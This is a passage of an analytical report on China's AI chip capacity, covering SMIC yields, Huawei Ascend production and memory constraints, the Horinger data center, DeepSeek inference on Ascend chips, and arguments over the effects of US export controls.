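SMIC doesn't publish its yields (the share of dies on a wafer that work), and outside figures vary widely. Tom's Hardware reports that about four in five of the dies SMIC makes for Cambricon, another Chinese AI chip designer, miss their targets for defects, speed or voltage. Sohail's *SMIC’s Current 5nm Yields Rumored To Be In The 60-70 Percent Range* reports a tipster's claim of 60 to 70 percent yields for a 5-nanometer process and notes that others disputed it.

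These figures could both be roughly right, because large dies are more likely to contain a defect. In the simplest model, where defects are scattered at random:

Yield = e^(−die area × defects per unit of area)

Huawei's Ascend 910C uses dies of 665 square millimeters. If one in five of them works, there are about 0.24 defects per square centimeter. At that rate, 38 percent of 400-square-millimeter dies would work, as would 71 percent of 140-square-millimeter dies, a plausible size for a phone processor.

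Huawei's newer Ascend 950 has two dies of about 400 square millimeters each, instead of 665. Epoch AI thinks Huawei made them smaller to improve the yield. In one example, a standard 300-millimeter wafer would produce about 54 working dies of the smaller size or 16 of the larger, so Huawei would get about twice as much usable silicon from the smaller dies.

Estimates of capacity differ too. TrendForce's *China Reportedly Aims to Boost 7nm, 5nm Output Fivefold in Two Years* (2026), citing Nikkei, put China's output of relatively advanced chips at fewer than 20,000 wafers, presumably per month, and reported a plan to reach 100,000 within one or two years. Analysts cited by 3DTested had expected SMIC alone to reach 45,000 a month by the end of 2025, though they may have counted some older processes.

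### How many Ascend processors Huawei makes

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei made 800,000 Ascend processors in 2025 and will make 1.5 million in 2026, compared with 4.5 million and 5.9 million for Nvidia. It based Huawei's 2026 figure on how much memory the company could get from each source and how many processors that memory could support. That figure matches a Wall Street Journal report of Huawei's expectations.

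| Processor | Estimated units in 2026 | Likely source of memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Chinese memory that is slower than high-bandwidth memory (HBM) |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Foreign HBM that was stockpiled or smuggled |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM |

The Ascend 950 has a TPP of about 8,000, half that of Nvidia's H100 from 2022 but above 4,800, the main US limit for American chips sold to China. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's output has the same total TPP as 880,000 H100s, and Nvidia's the same as 23 million. Even at the high end of the uncertainty range, Huawei's share is 6 percent.

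The 2025 figures are a poor measure of what China can make on its own, because much of that year's production used TSMC dies and Korean memory. Huawei had sold 907,000 of its 910C processors by the end of March 2026, according to *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026). Its stock of TSMC dies could have supplied all of them.

Memory is probably now a bigger limit on China's AI chip production than logic dies. At a yield of 38 percent, all the Ascend 950s in the table would take about 3,300 wafers a month, a fraction of even the lowest estimate of China's capacity, although SMIC also has to make phone processors and chips for Huawei's competitors.

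### High-bandwidth memory

Before the US controls on HBM took effect in December 2024, Chinese companies bought more than 10 million foreign stacks, enough for 1 million to 2 million Ascend processors. Epoch AI expects that stockpile to run out in 2026.

CXMT is the main Chinese replacement. SemiAnalysis estimates that CXMT used 5,000 wafers a month for HBM at the end of 2025 and will use 30,000 by the end of 2026 and 100,000 by the end of 2028. Epoch AI calculated the 240,000 processors in the table by assuming that Huawei would get 75 percent of CXMT's HBM in 2026, allowing for defects and a five-month production lag, and adding a small amount of HBM from another Chinese company, XMC.

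Chinese HBM is about two generations behind the best foreign memory. CXMT has progressed faster in ordinary DRAM, and some versions of Huawei's flagship phone now contain its DRAM chips. CXMT is still not on the Entity List. The Defense Department put it back on its list of Chinese military companies in June, according to DIGITIMES's *YMTC, CXMT relisting shows US-China tech controls are moving beyond chips* (2026), but that list doesn't stop anyone from selling tools to CXMT.

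Epoch AI estimates that if Huawei used only Chinese HBM, its output in 2028 would equal about 1 million H100s, or 1 percent of Nvidia's. Huawei's output would be 3.2 percent of Nvidia's if measured by memory bandwidth, which matters more for generating text. Under an optimistic forecast for Chinese memory factories, Huawei could make the equivalent of 12 million to 18 million H100s by 2030, less than a fifth of what Nvidia may produce in 2028.

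These long-range forecasts depend on equipment. CXMT needs precise etching machines to connect the layers of each stack, and BIS restricted some of these machines in the same rule that restricted the memory. A forecast based on planned wafer capacity could be too high if CXMT can't get enough of them, or too low if Chinese-made machines improve quickly.

### Imported machines and Chinese ones

Spending on chipmaking equipment in China totaled $49.6 billion in 2024, according to the industry association SEMI. The five largest foreign toolmakers accounted for at least $37 billion, or about three quarters. The two best-known Chinese toolmakers, Naura and AMEC, had combined revenue of about $5.4 billion, equal to 11 percent of the total, although Naura's figure includes other kinds of equipment.

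Press reports in early 2026 put Chinese toolmakers' share of China's chip equipment market at 35 percent in 2025, up from 25 percent a year earlier. The 2024 figure looks too high, because the five foreign companies left at most a quarter of the market for all other suppliers, including smaller Japanese and European toolmakers. The reports may have counted machines instead of their value, or only certain kinds of factories.

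China's dependence on imports seems to be falling. Its share of ASML's machine sales dropped from 41 percent in 2024 to 33 percent in 2025, partly because Chinese factories had stockpiled earlier. In December 2025 Reuters reported that the Chinese government was requiring chipmakers to use Chinese machines for at least half the equipment in new capacity, with exceptions for advanced production lines that had no suitable Chinese machines. SMIC kept expanding. TrendForce reports that it spent $8.1 billion on factories and equipment in 2025, partly because equipment was taking longer to arrive, and that it expected to spend about the same in 2026.

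Chinese toolmakers are strongest in cleaning, etching and deposition and weakest in lithography. Reuters reported that a team in Shenzhen had built a prototype extreme ultraviolet lithography machine that could generate the light but had not yet made working chips. Epoch AI doesn't expect China to produce its own advanced lithography machines until after 2030. SMIC's N+3 process is therefore better evidence of what its engineers can do with foreign machines than of what Chinese toolmakers can build. The toolmakers also still use many foreign subsystems.

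### The Horinger data center

Huawei's site in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, is one of China's largest AI data centers. Cottier and Bye, of Epoch AI, estimated its computing capacity in several steps:

1. They counted the cooling units in satellite images and used their type and size to estimate how much heat each building can remove. Nearly all the electricity that servers use turns into heat, so this also indicates how much power they can draw. Four buildings have enough cooling for AI chips, up to 286 megawatts in all.
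2. They looked for signs of operation, such as water vapor above the cooling towers and color smears from moving fans. Three of the four buildings were running, and the fourth was likely to start in December.
3. They reduced the capacity to match the reported share of racks in use in the area, about 76 percent. That left 170 megawatts for the three buildings.
4. They assumed that Huawei installs chips about four months after selling them. From its estimated sales, they inferred that the buildings contain about 105,000 Ascend 910C and 8,000 Ascend 910B processors.
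5. They counted each 910C as 0.76 of an H100. With the older processors, the total came to 81,000 H100-equivalents.

SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee is the largest AI data center in the world. The table below combines estimates from Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* and *Colossus 2*. The last two rows follow from the first three.

| | Horinger | Colossus 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Computing capacity in H100-equivalents | 81,000 | 1,112,000 |
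| Power for computing equipment | 170 megawatts | 946 megawatts |
| Capital cost | $6.4 billion | $35.8 billion |
| Power per H100-equivalent | 2.1 kilowatts | 0.85 kilowatts |
| Cost per H100-equivalent | $79,000 | $32,000 |

Horinger has about 7 percent of the capacity of Colossus 2. Cottier and Bye give a 90 percent range of 36,000 to 141,000 H100-equivalents for Horinger, so the share could be from 3 to 13 percent. The chip count is the least certain part of the estimate, because outsiders cannot see which processors are in the racks.

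Two other Chinese sites may be slightly larger than Horinger, and comparing single sites doesn't measure a country's total capacity. China also has imported Nvidia chips, and its companies rent others abroad. But the table suggests that computing on Chinese chips takes about two and a half times as much power and money. China has plenty of electricity, so the cost of the chips is probably the bigger problem.

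### Live traffic on Ascend chips

On December 1, 2026, DeepSeek released the software it uses to run its V4.1 Flash model on Huawei's Ascend 950 chips. The company said the system was already handling substantial user traffic, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026). Over two hours, the average request contained about 98,000 tokens of input. The median wait for the first word was 277 milliseconds, and the chips then generated about 138 tokens per second for each user.

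That speed was possible for such long requests because the chips had already processed most of the text. 凤凰网's *DeepSeek开源华为昇腾推理代码* (2026) gives a cache rate of 97.2 percent, so the system could reuse earlier results for all but about 2,800 tokens of an average request. Heavy reuse is normal in long conversations and coding tasks, but a new 98,000-token document would take much longer.

The figures also come from DeepSeek, which didn't give the share of its traffic that runs on Huawei's chips. They do show that a leading Chinese developer can serve customers on those chips. In April, DeepSeek had warned that its V4 model would have throughput problems until more Ascend 950s arrived in the second half of the year, according to the South China Morning Post. Fortune (2026) reported that DeepSeek expected to cut prices for the larger V4-Pro as Huawei increased production.

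Training on Ascend chips is harder. Epoch AI writes that DeepSeek tried to train a model on them but couldn't complete a run, even with help from Huawei's engineers, and went back to Nvidia chips. The South China Morning Post reported in April that the best Chinese models still depended on American chips for training, but Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* says Chinese chips are beginning to power training runs as well.

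Researchers disagree about how soon Huawei's software will catch up with Nvidia's. Epoch AI considers it years behind. Shan and Patel (2026), in *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*, call Huawei's ecosystem "already mature" and expect DeepSeek to rely mainly on it by 2028, or even 2027.

### The substitution argument

In December 2023, then Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo said of China, "No way are we going to let them catch up", according to CSIS. So far the controls have kept China from catching up in chip production. The Council on Foreign Relations argues that even if Huawei made a hundred times as many AI chips by 2027, it would have less than half of Nvidia's output. It warns that 3 million H200s would give China more computing power than it could make itself until at least 2028.

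Huang called the controls "a failure" in May 2025 and said Nvidia's share of China's AI chip market had fallen from nearly 95 percent to 50 percent in four years. That October, he said it had fallen to zero. He argues that Chinese companies would build on American technology if they could buy it, and that the controls give them both a reason to develop their own and customers for it. eHangzhou's *DeepSeek unveils AI model for domestic chips in symbolic break from Nvidia* (2026), published on a Chinese government website, also says the controls accelerated China's push for self-sufficiency.

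In September, Huawei shelved plans to sell AI chips abroad because it couldn't meet demand in China, as Shilov reported in *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* (2026). While Huawei can sell every chip it makes, it wouldn't lose many sales if Nvidia returned, so its sales don't yet suggest that it needs protection from Nvidia. The memory shortage limits Huawei more than competition does.

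The argument is stronger for software. When Nvidia chips are scarce, DeepSeek has a reason to spend months adapting its models to Huawei's Ascend chips, and other companies can then use its published code. Chinese developers would probably do less of this work if they could buy all the Nvidia chips they wanted. Epoch AI accepts that such cooperation could improve Huawei's chips faster than their specifications suggest.

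But selling chips to China works as a remedy only if China lets companies buy them. The US government licensed hundreds of thousands of H200s, and Chinese officials limited how many could enter the mainland. If the 600,000 reportedly waiting in Hong Kong had been let in, they would have added computing power equal to two thirds of Huawei's 2026 output. Much of Chinese chipmakers' protection from American competition therefore now comes from the Chinese government. The government may have decided not to depend on American suppliers because of the controls, but relaxing the controls hasn't reversed that decision.

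### What China would have built anyway

The Chinese government was trying to replace foreign chips long before October 2022. It set up a national chip investment fund in 2014, and its Made in China 2025 plan of 2015 called for Chinese suppliers to meet 70 percent of the country's chip needs by 2025. CXMT was founded in 2016, and Huawei released its first Ascend 910 in 2019. China would therefore have tried to make AI chips under any American policy.

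American restrictions also began before 2022. 凤凰网's *DeepSeek直击核心，交出了国产芯片最需要的命脉* (2026) traces the industry's change of attitude to May 2019, when the United States put Huawei on the Entity List. Around that time the Netherlands, under American pressure, stopped SMIC from getting an extreme ultraviolet machine. A comparison of Chinese production before and after October 2022 would miss the effects of these earlier measures.

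Without the controls, Huawei would probably have kept using TSMC. It would have more and better processors, but SMIC would have lacked its most important customer for advanced chips. SMIC might have bought extreme ultraviolet machines and made better chips, though it would have had to compete with TSMC for orders. Chinese toolmakers would have had more trouble persuading factories to try their machines when better foreign ones were available.

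The controls have probably reduced the number and quality of Chinese AI processors while increasing demand for Chinese chip factories, memory and chipmaking tools. Supporters and critics of the controls can therefore both cite evidence for their view. The size of each effect is uncertain, because the Chinese government's subsidies and buying rules would have created some of the same demand even without the controls.

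SMIC's results show how hard it is to separate these causes. Its revenue reached a record $3.19 billion in the third quarter of 2026, and its profit more than doubled from a year earlier, according to *SMIC's Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates* (Ma, 2026). The article, published in the state-run Global Times, cites industry observers who call the shift to Chinese chips irreversible. But SMIC attributed the results to strong demand for power-management, specialty memory and controller chips, most of which are not the advanced chips that the US controls target. The worldwide AI boom would have raised demand for these chips even without the controls.

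### Lost American sales

Nvidia has the clearest losses. After the H20 license requirement took effect in April 2025, Nvidia lost $2.5 billion in sales that quarter, on top of its $4.5 billion charge, and expected to lose another $8 billion in sales the next quarter. It sold no H20s in China that next quarter, but sold about $650 million worth to a customer elsewhere, according to Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive*. Even so, its data-center computing revenue was 50 percent higher than a year before, because other buyers wanted more chips than ever.

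Toolmakers' forecasts of their losses have been less reliable. Lam Research predicted that the October 2022 rule would cut its 2023 revenue by $2 billion to $2.5 billion. But Chinese factories then bought large numbers of less restricted machines, and China's share of Applied Materials' revenue rose from 28 percent in fiscal 2022 to 37 percent in fiscal 2024. Applied Materials also expected the Affiliates Rule to cost it about $710 million through fiscal 2026, but BIS then suspended the rule.

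The long-term cost is harder to estimate. A Chinese factory that qualifies a Naura machine may keep buying Naura machines for years, even if the United States relaxes its rules. Some of those sales would have gone to Naura anyway under the Chinese government's equipment requirement.

### China's objections and countermeasures

The Chinese government says the United States uses national security as a pretext. Xinhua's *China says U.S. abuse of export controls disrupts global semiconductor industrial, supply* (2026) reports that, after BIS issued its guidance on Chinese subsidiaries, a Commerce Ministry spokesperson said American controls had seriously damaged Chinese companies and the world's chip supply chains. In July the Chinese embassy in Washington told the United States to stop "politicising, weaponising and ideologising" trade and technology, according to Chow.

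China has also imposed its own restrictions. In May 2023 it barred operators of important infrastructure from buying Micron's memory chips, citing security risks. That August it began requiring export licenses for gallium and germanium, two metals used in specialized chips and optics. In December 2024, a day after BIS published its rule on chipmaking tools, China banned exports of both metals to the United States, along with antimony. It suspended the ban in November 2025, initially for a year.

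Rare earths gave China more leverage. China responded to American tariffs in April 2025 by requiring export licenses for seven rare earths and for magnets that contain them. Some carmakers had to stop production within weeks. China granted licenses to some American and European suppliers in June, then in October announced the much broader controls that it suspended after the Busan summit.

On June 22, 2026, during the truce, China put ten American organizations on its export control list. Hsiao (2026), in *China places 10 US entities on export control list, restricts dual-use exports*, reports that Chinese companies can't sell them goods with both civilian and military uses. Nobody else may transfer such goods from China to them either, so the ban also applies to resellers in other countries, much as the American rules do. China announced the listings about two weeks after the Defense Department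 relisted CXMT and the memory maker YMTC, and may have been responding to that decision.
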